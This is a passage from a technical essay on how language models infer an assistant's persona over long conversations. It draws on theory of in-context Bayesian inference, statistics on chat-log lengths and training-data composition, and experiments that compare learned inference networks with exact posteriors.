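Here $T$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ is an upper limit on $\ln(1/\text{prior})$ for the true concept, $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining error and $b^*$ is a further factor from their analysis. The first term comes from not knowing the concept in advance, and it falls as the prompt gets longer. The second term doesn't contain $T$ directly, so more examples don't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why the assumption is needed with a model whose training data contain no numbers or mathematical symbols. One can't expect such a model to work out 2 × 3 from a prompt.

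The size of $\kappa$ for a long conversation depends mostly on where the conversation comes from. If persona B writes it, and conversations in use have the same lengths as in training, $\kappa$ is at most 10 at any length. This is because B accounts for a tenth of the training conversations, so the mixture gives every conversation at least a tenth of the probability that B gives it. If long conversations are more common in use than in training, $\kappa$ grows by the ratio of the two frequencies. But if no training persona would have written the conversation, $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with its length, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

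Other conditions can replace the density ratio. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives a penalty proportional to the *Wasserstein distance* between training and test inputs, which is roughly how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Only the network's shortfall from exact inference grows with this distance; the uncertainty that an exact reasoner would also have depends on the new inputs alone. Unlike $d/e$, this bound shrinks as the test inputs become more similar to the training inputs. But it requires a distance between inputs, which is hard to define for conversations because adding "not" to one instruction can reverse what the Assistant should do. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) instead focuses on architecture. In its theory, insensitivity to the order of the data protects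 a model on sequences longer than those in training. This protection is hard to apply to dialogue, where the order of the turns matters.

### Two wrong hypotheses

In an online note, *A Research Question*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gives an example of what can happen when no training source fits. He imagines a transformer trained on sequences of two symbols, in which the first symbol appears at a rate of 2/3 in some sequences and 1/3 in the others. The trained network then reads a sequence in which the rate is 1/2.

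Suppose both kinds of training sequence are equally common. Each appearance of the first symbol doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each appearance of the second symbol halves them. If the symbols have appeared $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, the exact log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(2/3\mid x)}{P(1/3\mid x)}=(n_1-n_2)\ln 2.$$

When the true rate is 1/2, the difference $n_1-n_2$ is a random walk that goes up or down by one with each symbol. Its typical size after $n$ symbols is $\sqrt n$. A difference of 10 is therefore typical after 100 symbols, and it corresponds to odds of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. About 37% of such sequences favor one hypothesis by at least these odds, although both hypotheses are false. After 10,000 symbols the typical odds are $2^{100}$ to 1.

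The exact reasoner never settles on one rate in this example, because a random walk keeps coming back to zero. It becomes almost certain of one, stays that way for a long time, and later becomes almost certain of the other. When one of the wrong hypotheses is closer to the truth, as A was to persona C, the posterior settles on it.

A reasoner that sticks to either rate pays for it. Compared with predicting 1/2, the extra loss per symbol is

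$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{2/3}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/3}\approx 0.059\text{ nats}.$$

Over 100 symbols this comes to 5.9 nats, so the reasoner typically gives the whole sequence about 1/360 of the probability that a fair coin would give it. Yet the reasoner starts with the correct prediction of 1/2, because at even odds it averages 2/3 and 1/3. As Huszár points out, a reasoner that kept its weight spread over both hypotheses would do better here than one that follows Bayes' rule.

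This is misspecification in the terms of the last section, and the exact reasoner's inference gap is zero throughout. A network that kept predicting 1/2 would have a gap of about 0.057 nats per symbol whenever the exact reasoner is nearly certain. It would also predict better than the exact reasoner, so an inference gap can help on text from a new source.

A conversation can have the same structure. If an Assistant ends half of its replies with an offer of help, it falls exactly between A and B. After 100 turns, the evidence will typically have moved the log-odds about 4.5 nats toward one or the other, changing the odds by a factor of about 90.

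Low training loss is weak evidence that a real network will copy the exact reasoner here, because the relevant contexts hardly ever occur in training. Among training sequences of 100 symbols, about 1% have counts that differ by 10 or less, compared with 73% of the sequences with a true rate of 1/2. At 1,000 symbols, fewer than one training sequence in $10^{20}$ is as balanced as an ordinary test sequence. The maximum density ratio is about $1.061^n$, which is 361 at 100 symbols and around $4\times10^{25}$ at 1,000. Huszár allows that the network might match the exact reasoner, do better than it, or produce garbage.

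### Equal loss, different behaviour

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, including Huszár, 2024) turns this into a general argument. Two language models can have the same test loss and still behave very differently on inputs that are rare or absent in the training distribution, so one cannot predict the behaviour from the loss. The paper calls this *non-identifiability*.

The clearest case is an input with probability zero. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training and there is no exact answer for how to continue it. The network can still satisfy the first rule by adding enough *b*'s. On eight-symbol prompts that break the second rule, it did so 43.7% of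 the time, averaged over twenty training runs. Untrained networks never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term on such prompts, using helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original, but they followed the first rule at widely different rates.

A second result applies more directly to long conversations, because they usually have a positive probability, however small. Reizinger and colleagues use the setting of Xie and colleagues, in which a prompt is a series of examples of one hidden concept. They prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ and any sufficiently long prompt, some distribution is within a divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the training distribution and gives the wrong top answer.

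The proof builds such a distribution by copying the training distribution everywhere except after prompts of this kind, where it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If these are $a$ and $b$, the swap costs

$$(a-b)\ln\frac ab$$

nats each time. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.05$ that is about 2.5 nats, a large error. But the average loss counts it only as often as such prompts occur. If one training sequence in a million ends this way, the average cost is 0.0000025 nats, and as prompts get longer their probability falls towards zero.

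This complicates the persona-convergence argument. As a conversation gets longer, the exact posterior becomes more certain, provided the personas remain distinguishable. But longer conversations are also rarer, so errors on them add less to a network's training loss. The theorem shows that a bad distribution with low loss exists, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. To swap the answers only on long prompts, a network would need some way to recognise them.

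Reizinger and colleagues describe a further kind of non-identifiability, in which two networks compute exactly the same function with different weights but respond differently to the same further training. They cite an experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. After further training, the larger network's accuracy differed by about 10% from that of an ordinary large network with the same pretraining loss. Since post-training starts from the base model's weights, even a complete record of the base model's predictions wouldn't be enough to determine how the finished assistant behaves late in a conversation.

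### What the architecture and optimizer favour

The architecture and the optimizer make some low-loss networks much easier for training to reach than others, a preference that researchers call *inductive bias*. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to it, since low loss didn't require the network to follow the matching rule on broken strings. They also cite evidence that neural networks tend towards simple functions and learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This gives some reason to expect regular behaviour in long conversations. A network that keeps a running total of the evidence at turn 50 would probably need extra machinery to do something quite different at turn 500.

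Experiments by Feder and Urbanke in *Learning Source Structure* (2026) support this view. They trained a two-layer transformer on data much like Huszár's, sequences of zeros and ones in which the rate of ones was either 0.2 or 0.8. The network closely followed exact inference at the rates they tested.

To test sequences that no hypothesis fits, Feder and Urbanke used a richer source with 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. In the training sequences, the two numbers evolved independently. For the test, they scrambled the symbols so that reading them as the original pairs no longer gave two independent series. An exact reasoner that still assumes independence can never fit such a sequence, and for one setting they calculated that its extra loss would approach 2.237 bits per token (a bit is 0.693 nats). After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for exact inference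 and 2.309 for the transformer. The gap was larger at 32 tokens, where the two-layer network was 0.209 bits worse than exact inference and four-layer networks were 0.062 bits worse.

In another of their tests, the source changed after 256 tokens, although nothing in training indicated that it would. Replacing both of the series' transition rules gave the transformer an extra loss of 0.350 bits, close to the 0.345 predicted from exact inference. The transformer therefore matched exact inference even where exact inference forecast poorly. Feder and Urbanke explain this match by noting that the exact forecast depends on the past only through certain summaries, such as counts. The transformer's attention layers can collect these summaries, counting the same way even on a scrambled sequence, and the rest of the network learns to map them to a forecast.

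In small-scale experiments, however, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues found that their transformers were less prone than exact inference to collapse onto a single source (*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, 2025). They compare this to *tempered* Bayesian inference, in which each piece of evidence counts for less than its full weight. In Huszár's example, if each symbol counted for a quarter of its weight, a difference of 10 would give odds of about 6 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and the extra loss at that point would be 0.028 nats instead of 0.059. Tempering helps when every hypothesis is wrong but slows convergence when one is right, so a network that behaved this way in a long conversation would assign the Assistant's persona less probability than the evidence warrants.

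Both results show orderly behaviour where the training loss only weakly constrains the network, but the kind of order differs. Inductive bias can even pull a network away from the exact answer on ordinary training inputs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reproduces a known case, in which small transformers trained on many distinct tasks behave as though the tasks came from a smooth, unlimited range, although treating them as a finite list would give a lower loss.

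Training can also teach a model things it was never directly supervised on. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and withheld one entry of the rule from all direct supervision. The networks could still recover the entry, because a wrong value for it spoils predictions at later steps, and that error shows up in the loss. A long conversation might benefit in a similar way if the skills it needs also affect predictions in common text. Gray presents the result as an existence proof and leaves open when large-scale language training would produce anything similar.

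None of this shows that the behaviour favoured by inductive bias is close to exact inference over personas. The reasoner with a ten-reply memory was simple and regular too, but it wasn't exact. One could test regularity itself by training the same architecture several times from different random starting points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) released 45 such training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. One could give these models the same long conversations and compare their predictions turn by turn. Agreement would be modest evidence that their inference is close to exact, because networks of the same design can share the same error. If two models of the same size, trained on the same text, disagreed late in a conversation, one could conclude that at least one of them had an inference gap there without knowing the exact answer.

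## How rare long assistant conversations are in training text

The share $e$ of training positions that come late in a long assistant conversation depends on how much of the training text is assistant conversation and how much of that conversation comes late. Collections of chat logs give a rough idea of how much comes late. The amount of assistant conversation in the training text has to be found in training recipes, which only some developers publish.

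### Conversation lengths in chat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who were given free access in return for permission to publish their chats. The average conversation had 2.52 rounds, counting a user's request and the reply as one round. About 59% stopped after one round, and 3.7% went beyond ten. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had made public through share links. These averaged 4.62 rounds, with a median of 2.

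Both groups call a round a "turn", but other researchers use that word for a single message. Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, studied ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users of a browser extension chose to share. They found that 65.5% of the conversations ended within ten turns, which is only five rounds. Gosling and Dale (2023), in *PIPPA*, gathered 25,940 role-play conversations with invented characters on the website Character.AI and reported a median of 10 turns and a mean of 40.41. Their 1,049,015 entries also average about 40 per conversation, so these turns must be messages too.

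For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 regular users to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The table uses messages as the common unit for all five collections.

| Collection | Mean as published | Mean in messages | Median in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.52 rounds | 5.0 | 2 |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | 4.62 rounds | 9.2 | 4 |
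| Donated histories (Karnam and colleagues) | 6.0 rounds | 12.0 | not given |
| ShareGPT (Deng and colleagues) | 16.48 messages | 16.5 | 6 |
| PIPPA (Gosling and Dale) | 40.41 messages | 40.4 | 10 |

Even in a common unit, the figures depend on which conversations are counted. Zhao and colleagues list ShareGPT at 3.51 rounds per conversation, less than half the figure implied by Deng and colleagues' mean. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a mean of 11.2 rounds for the Gemini conversations it analysed from ShareChat, while Yan and colleagues give 4.92 for all the Gemini conversations in ShareChat. The median for the analysed conversations was only 3, so a few very long ones must be raising the mean.

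Conversation length also depends on the setting. Karnam and colleagues accepted donated histories only from people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These histories averaged 6.0 rounds per conversation, while those of 300 WildChat users selected under the same conditions averaged 2.6. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service deployment in which the median conversation had three user messages and the 95th percentile was ten.

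These are all chat logs rather than pretraining corpora. A developer may train on all of this text or none of it.

### Where the text in chat logs sits

Although the typical conversation is short, long ones account for a disproportionate share of the text. Deng and colleagues' figures imply that at least 79% of the messages in ShareGPT belong to conversations with more than ten messages, and that at least 58% of all messages come after the tenth message in their conversation. In WildChat, the 3.7% of conversations with more than ten rounds contain at least 16% of all rounds.

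If conversation lengths have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then a message picked at random comes from a conversation whose average length is

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

For PIPPA, whose conversation lengths have a standard deviation of 145 messages, this is about 561 messages, although the median conversation has 10. One conversation of 11,491 messages accounts for 126 of the 561. The same formula gives about 59 rounds for the donated ChatGPT histories.

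So late turns needn't be rare *within* chat data. Complete logs like these would give a developer plenty of late turns to train on, though many would come from a small number of users. Some of the longest logs may also contain several separate conversations. Deng and colleagues suspect that people with more than 700 messages in a chat never opened a new one when they changed the subject.

Some kinds of conversation run longer than others, which affects the prior over personas. Suppose role-play makes up 5% of conversations and averages 40 messages, while all others average 5. Role-play then supplies about 30% of the messages, and a still larger share of the late ones if its lengths are as skewed as in PIPPA. An exact reasoner trained on this mixture would treat length as evidence, so at message 200 it would give more weight to invented characters than it did at the start, even if nothing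 in the text had pointed to one. This shift involves no inference gap, but it would work against the persona-convergence argument.

### Training windows and long distances

During training, a network reads text through a window of fixed length, so short documents are packed together and long ones are cut into pieces. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reviewed the published recipes of four model families (Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3) and found that each processed over 95% of its pretraining tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

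An average round in WildChat has about 737 tokens, so a window of 8,192 tokens holds about eleven rounds. ShareChat's replies are longer, so the same window holds six or seven of its rounds. If a 200-round conversation occurred in the corpus, the network would process its last rounds without the first 180 or so. It would train on text from late in the conversation, but it would never have to use the first reply to predict the last one. In this stage, a reasoner that remembered only the last ten replies would do almost as well as an exact one. Fine-tuning can have the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained a chatbot on WildChat, they split every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens into several.

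Most web documents are too short to contain a long conversation. Freeburg counted tokens per document in public corpora and found medians between 244 and 614 for web text, compared with 77,297 for a collection of books. Freeburg could not regenerate several of the original counts, but new counts for three of the web corpora agreed with the originals.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, examined what such data do to a network's use of distant text. Most large models encode how far apart two tokens are, and they have to learn from examples how to use each distance. A training sequence $s$ of length $|s|$ contains $|s|-i$ pairs of tokens at distance $i$, or none if it is too short, so the number of examples of distance $i$ in a corpus $\mathcal C$ is

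$$f(i)=\sum_{s\in\mathcal C}\max(|s|-i,\,0).$$

Few pairs of tokens in training sequences are far apart. Even if every sequence fills the window, only 25% of pairs are at least half a window apart, and 6.25% are at least three quarters of a window apart. Short documents reduce these shares further. An and colleagues found that they fell below 20% and 5% in a common pretraining corpus with a window of 2,048 tokens.

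They then trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on windows of 2,048 tokens and one on windows of 4,096. Every 10 billion training tokens, they measured each model's *effective context length*, defined here as the longest input from which it could retrieve at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the longer window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But when its effective length reached 1,280 tokens, each model had been trained on about 100 billion examples of that distance, so the frequency of the distance predicted performance better than the window size did.

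Two small models are weak evidence for a general law, but An and colleagues also tested the explanation on fully trained models. They changed how the models encode the distance between tokens, so that rare long distances reused the encodings of common shorter ones. With no further training, this raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B on long-context benchmarks by more than ten points. The models could evidently use distant text better than their undertrained encodings of long distances allowed.

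In 2024 measurements, most open models had an effective length of less than half their training length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) still lists under-trained positions among three causes of short effective context. The 2024 results may be a poor guide to current models, which often get a separate stage of training on long text. The measurements also tested models on numbers that appear once, whereas a persona leaves traces in every reply, including the most recent, so inferring it may depend less on distant text.

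### What long-context training uses

In a long-context stage near the end of pretraining, developers widen the context window and change the data to suit it. *Instella* (2025) trained on 20 billion tokens with 64K windows and another 20 billion with windows of up to 256K. It excluded documents shorter than the window from the long data, and mixed short and long data at a ratio of about 4 to 6.

Selecting training text by length brings in whatever kinds of documents are long. Olmo 3, a fully open model, had a long-context stage of 50 billion tokens. According to Freeburg, 66.1% of that was replayed data from the previous stage, and nearly all the rest was scientific PDFs, with no books or transcripts. This trains the network to follow a single document over tens of thousands of tokens, but the document is a paper written in the same style throughout.

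Long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step, dominated the longest documents in another model's training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that this skewed the model toward reasoning-style output at the expense of other long-context behaviour, so the developers cut the traces back. This is a small real example of a network using length as evidence about the kind of text it is in, as in the role-play calculation above.

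Newer recipes add *agent trajectories*, which are records of a model carrying out a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. *ZGCM-1* (2026) extends the context window from 16K to 256K tokens over three stages and raises the share of agent data from 1.50% to 3.30%. *TrajLong* (2026) uses a 256K window and combines 10 billion tokens of material compiled from trajectories with 30 billion tokens of background text, which includes "instructions and logs".

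In one respect, these trajectories resemble a long assistant conversation more closely than a scientific paper does, because a model wrote much of the text that the next step depends on. However, the model is usually interacting with a terminal or a search engine rather than a person, and little of what these tools return would help to tell a patient persona from a curt one. TrajLong also turns its trajectories into retrieval and state-tracking exercises, with the context first and a series of questions and answers after it, so the result doesn't closely resemble a chat.

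### AI-generated web pages

Assistant text can also reach a training set through the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to build many pretraining corpora. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors with a statistical model. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate for English-only pages was 32.8%.

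The estimate counts web pages with at least 500 characters of text, not dialogues. A page that meets this threshold can be much shorter than a single chatbot reply. The count includes product descriptions that a model wrote and human-written articles that a model revised. It doesn't measure how many tokens these pages contribute, or how many of the pages pass the filters that developers apply before training.

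Published chat transcripts are probably a tiny part of the total. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to qualify. If one snapshot contained all 142,808 ShareChat conversations, they would make up fewer than one in ten thousand of those pages. ShareChat is surely incomplete, but it would have to be missing a great many conversations for published transcripts to be more than a tiny part.

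AI-generated pages could still affect persona inference by exposing models to the prose style of assistants. In a 2026 crawl, a large share of the pages have that style, but they are mostly separate articles, which don't train a model to track who is speaking through hundreds of exchanges with a user.

### Chat data in open training recipes

Many developers now put conversational data into *mid-training*, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists every source in its 100 billion tokens of mid-training data. Tulu 3 SFT, a set of instructions and replies, supplies 1.1%, an older collection of tasks written as instructions supplies 5.0%, and several sets of reasoning traces together supply about 8.3%. The developers also used chat logs from WildChat as positive examples for the classifier that rated the quality of ordinary web pages, so the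 logs influenced which pages were selected.

The 1.1% is 1.1 billion tokens in 1.45 million documents, or about 760 tokens each. That is roughly the length of one average WildChat round, so few of these documents can be long conversations. The set is about 0.02% of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model's whole pretraining, well below the 0.087% at which the $d/e$ bound stopped ruling out blind guessing in the earlier example. The 0.02% is only a rough estimate of $e$, because the web portion also contains some dialogue, and text that comes last in training probably has more influence than its share suggests.

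Long conversations can also make up a different share of the training signal than of the training mixture. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes mid-training on natural text, question-answer pairs and agent trajectories in a chat format, with windows of up to 512K tokens. Its developers choose which tokens in an example contribute to the loss, so a long conversation could be in the data while the network learns to predict only selected passages of it. For TrajLong, the developers instead trained on every token, including the questions.

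The proportion is far higher in post-training, which consists largely of assistant dialogue. The fine-tuning data for *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) include multi-turn chatbot conversations in a mixture of about 16 billion tokens. But the examples tend to be short. In *Priming* (2026), over 95% of the instruction samples have fewer than 32K tokens (about 43 rounds of average WildChat length), and the longer ones may not be conversations. *MT-OSC* (2026) notes that ToolACE, a public set of multi-turn conversations about using software tools, has no conversations longer than four turns.

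Reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own writing more directly, because the model generates the text that earns the reward. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes an open pipeline with fine-tuning on long inputs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The context window is 262,144 tokens, enough for about 350 average WildChat rounds. A model that solves long problems this way learns to continue from its own earlier text, but that experience carries over to conversation only as far as working through a problem resembles answering a person who keeps changing the subject. Xu and colleagues released their fine-tuning mixture, so anyone could count the long dialogues in it.

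These kinds of data make long, self-written contexts less rare for an assistant in 2026 than for a base model trained only on web text. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can say how large the difference is for the most widely used assistants, because their developers don't publish their training mixtures and have far more conversation logs than any public collection. Yan and colleagues say that commercial systems typically continue to learn from such logs, and they put ChatGPT's audience at more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. If a company trained on its longest conversations uncut, $e$ could be hundreds of times larger than the Olmo 3 estimate. If it split or discarded them, the extra logs would add little.

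### Whole conversations and their parts

Nearly every long text is new to the model processing it. If an exact reasoner gave each token in a 100,000-token conversation a probability of one half, the whole conversation would have a probability of about $10^{-30{,}103}$. A novel of the same length is just as improbable, but models continue novels without obvious trouble. The improbability of a whole conversation is weak evidence of an inference gap, because its parts may still be common.

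Some elements of long assistant conversations are very common in training text. The web has many short exchanges between two people. In the online discussions that *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) collected in five languages, most threads had two participants, the most common length was two to five turns, and very few went past ten. Instructions with a single helpful reply are standard in mid-training, and about a quarter of web pages contain assistant-style prose.

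Other parts of long assistant conversations are scarcer in training text. Books give models practice at following one voice through a long text, but their share of open corpora has shrunk. Freeburg puts it at about 15% of The Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the first LLaMA mixture in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has no source of books. Long exchanges between people also exist, such as transcripts of UK Parliament sittings, which have a median length of 45,251 tokens. Freeburg recommends such records as training data because long plain text is otherwise hard to find.

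A 500-message conversation with an assistant is an unusual combination of these parts. It has the short back-and-forth of a forum thread and the length of a book, and the model wrote half of the messages. None of the open recipes above includes a figure for how much of this kind of text it contains. A network might handle the conversation well by applying what it learned from each part, or it might need a skill that it didn't learn from any of them, such as adding up weak evidence about a speaker over hundreds of replies.

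## Learned inference networks compared with exact posteriors

A language model's inference about personas has no exact posterior to compare it with, but statisticians train similar networks on data from simulators they wrote themselves. In that setting, they can compute the posterior, or sample from it with a slow method they trust, and measure how far the network's estimate is from it.

### Two ways to train an inference network

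The café forecaster of Müller and colleagues is a *prior-data fitted network*, so called because its prior comes entirely from the simulated datasets it trained on. *Neural posterior estimation* instead trains a network to output the posterior over a hidden parameter $\theta$, such as the slope of a line:

1. Draw $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $D$ from the model with that $\theta$.
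3. Show the network $D$ and have it output a distribution $q(\theta\mid D)$.
4. Adjust the weights to lower $-\ln q(\theta\mid D)$ at the $\theta$ from step 1, and repeat.

No step computes a posterior. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, explain why the network learns one anyway. Averaged over simulated datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid D)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D\mid\theta}\big[-\ln q(\theta\mid D)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

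The left side of the equation is the average inference gap. Estimating it directly requires drawing a dataset and then a parameter from that dataset's exact posterior. Estimating the right side requires only drawing a parameter from the prior and simulating a dataset from that parameter. Both procedures produce the same pairs with the same probabilities, so the simulated pairs can supply the training targets. The equality holds only if the datasets come from the assumed model.

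Researchers can also swap the two distributions in the divergence. The network then generates parameters, and the training loss compares the network's probability for each sample with $p(D,\theta)$. The datasets can come from any source, including real measurements that the model doesn't fit, but the researchers need a formula for $p(D,\theta)$.

The choice of divergence can greatly affect prediction. On a nonlinear regression problem with one input, Mittal and colleagues report an average prediction loss of 16.1 for a transformer trained with the four steps above, 0.39 for the same design trained with the swapped divergence, and 0.37 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. A likely reason for the difference is that very different parameters can produce the same curve. The four-step training spreads probability over all of these parameters, and some of it falls on values in between,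 which produce bad curves. Mittal and colleagues also tested unfamiliar tasks, misspecified models and real data, and their results overall favour the swapped divergence for prediction.

A prior-data fitted network avoids the problem because its loss depends only on its predictions. A language model's loss also depends only on its predictions, so the 16.1 is no reason to expect a language model to predict poorly.

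### Agreement with exact and sampled posteriors

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to output posteriors for three families of statistical models and tested them on 50 simulated and 17 real datasets. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 parameter values from the network and compared them with samples from the analytic posterior, or from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo where no analytic solution existed. They measured the difference with a classifier, which scores 0.5 if it can't tell the two sets of values apart and 1 if it always can.

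| Model family | Data | Network | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | simulated | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| Generalized linear models | real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | simulated | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| Factor analysis | real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | simulated | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Gaussian mixtures | real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The rival methods fitted a separate distribution to each dataset, so they had no error from sharing one network across datasets. They still did worse than the shared network, mainly because most of them could represent only simple distribution shapes. In these problems, a flexible output distribution helped more than a separate fit for each dataset.

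The real datasets are the more interesting test because they didn't come from the simulator. The reference posterior still assumes the simulator's model, so a poor fit between model and data affects both sides of the comparison, and the score reflects only the network's inference. For generalized linear models, the score was about the same on real and simulated data, but for factor analysis it was clearly worse on real data. By another distance measure, the network did worse than several rivals on the real factor-analysis data, which Reuter and colleagues suspect is a numerical problem. With 20 or 50 parameters, the network did about as well as its rivals, but no better. When Reuter and colleagues shifted the test data away from the training distribution, the network's accuracy held up for small shifts and got steadily worse for larger ones.

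A reference sampler has its own errors. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) tested a posterior with eight separate peaks arranged in a circle. Their network's samples had a divergence of 0.273 from the true posterior, compared with 0.254 for a conventional sampler. If they had used the sampler as the reference, they couldn't have told how much of the disagreement between the two came from the network.

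### Changed noise and many candidates

Shreshtth and colleagues trained networks to estimate 20 regression coefficients and tested them under ten kinds of noise. An attention-based network had an average squared error of 1.72 with ordinary bell-shaped noise, 1.56 with three times as much noise, and between 1.54 and 1.73 with skewed noise. The error was highest, at 3.36, when a fifth of the noise came from a separate cluster. Even then, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 95.5% of the time.

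This apparent robustness is relative to the true coefficients, not to an exact posterior. Exact inference should become less accurate when the noise triples, so an error that stays the same probably comes mostly from the network itself.

Another of their experiments resembles a choice among personas. The coefficients always came from a fixed list of candidate sets, which was the same in training and testing. The network received between 10 and 30 observations and estimated the coefficients behind them. The attention-based network's squared error was 0.043 with 5 candidates, 0.102 with 10, and 2.370 with 50. With 50 candidates, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 62.3% of the time. A simpler network that summed its encodings of the observations had an error of 6.242 with 50 candidates, worse than the 4.822 of ridge regression, a standard method that did not use the list.

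An exact reasoner would make almost no error in any of these cases. In this experiment, each observation favours the true candidate over a typical rival by about 180 nats on average, so ten observations identify it with near certainty. Nearly all of the network's error with 50 candidates is therefore a failure of inference, and it occurs without any change of distribution. More training might have reduced this error, since the networks made only 100 passes over their training tasks. Still, the networks became overconfident when they had to learn more candidates, and a language model has to distinguish far more than 50 kinds of speaker.

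When the test distribution does change, one needs to separate the network's own error from error that exact inference would also make. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, did this by running a sampler with the same assumptions and data as their transformer. They drew the regression coefficients from Student's t-distributions, where a lower $\nu$ makes extreme values more common. A network trained only at $\nu\approx 20$ stayed accurate down to $\nu\approx 2.7$. It got worse at $\nu=1$ and below, where extreme values are so common that the distribution has no mean. The sampler, which assumed the same training range, failed in nearly the same places. Most of the failure therefore came from misspecification, so a network with no inference gap would have failed there too. Feder and Urbanke found similar agreement on their scrambled sequences.

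### Gaps that shrink with more data, and gaps that don't

A longer conversation provides more evidence, so it matters how an inference network's error changes with the number of observations. Young studied this for *neural processes*, which encode each data point separately, average the codes and predict from the average. The exact answer comes from a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves whose posterior can be calculated with a formula.

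The average leaves out how the points are spread. Young gives an example with two points between 0 and 1, where a point at $x$ gets the code $\sqrt2\cos(\pi x)$. Points at 0.10 and 0.90 have codes of about 1.345 and −1.345, and points at 0.45 and 0.55 have codes of about 0.221 and −0.221. Both pairs average to zero, so the network cannot distinguish them. But the exact posterior variance of the hidden quantity is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, because points near the middle provide little information about it.

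The exact variance depends on the average of the *squared* codes. A network that receives only the average code has to assume a typical value for the average square. With $n$ points the real value differs from the typical one by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, and the divergence grows with the square of that difference. In the case with one code per point, the average gap in the variance approaches

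$$\frac{1}{8n}\ \text{nats}.$$

If the network also averages the squares and products of the codes, the gap falls roughly as $1/n^2$. Young checked both rates numerically with three codes per point. With plain averages, the gap was 0.0082 nats at 50 points and 0.0014 at 500. With the squares and products included, it was 0.0016 at 50 points and 0.000028 at 500. The fitted rates were $n^{-0.81}$ and $n^{-1.75}$, somewhat slower than the theory predicts. These calculations use an idealised encoder and datasets drawn from the assumed prior, so a trained network could do worse on unusual data.

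The neural process also makes an error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty of a forecast depends on where the data points are, not on the values measured there. The neural process calculates its uncertainty from codes that combine locations and values. Young fixed the locations, redrew the values many times and recorded how much a trained network's variance estimate changed. The part due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008 as the dataset grew from 5 to 1,000 points, but the part due to the underlying curve stayed at about 0.21. Young cautions that this dependence isn't always a mistake, because the values may be legitimate evidence about uncertainty when the prior isn't fixed and known.

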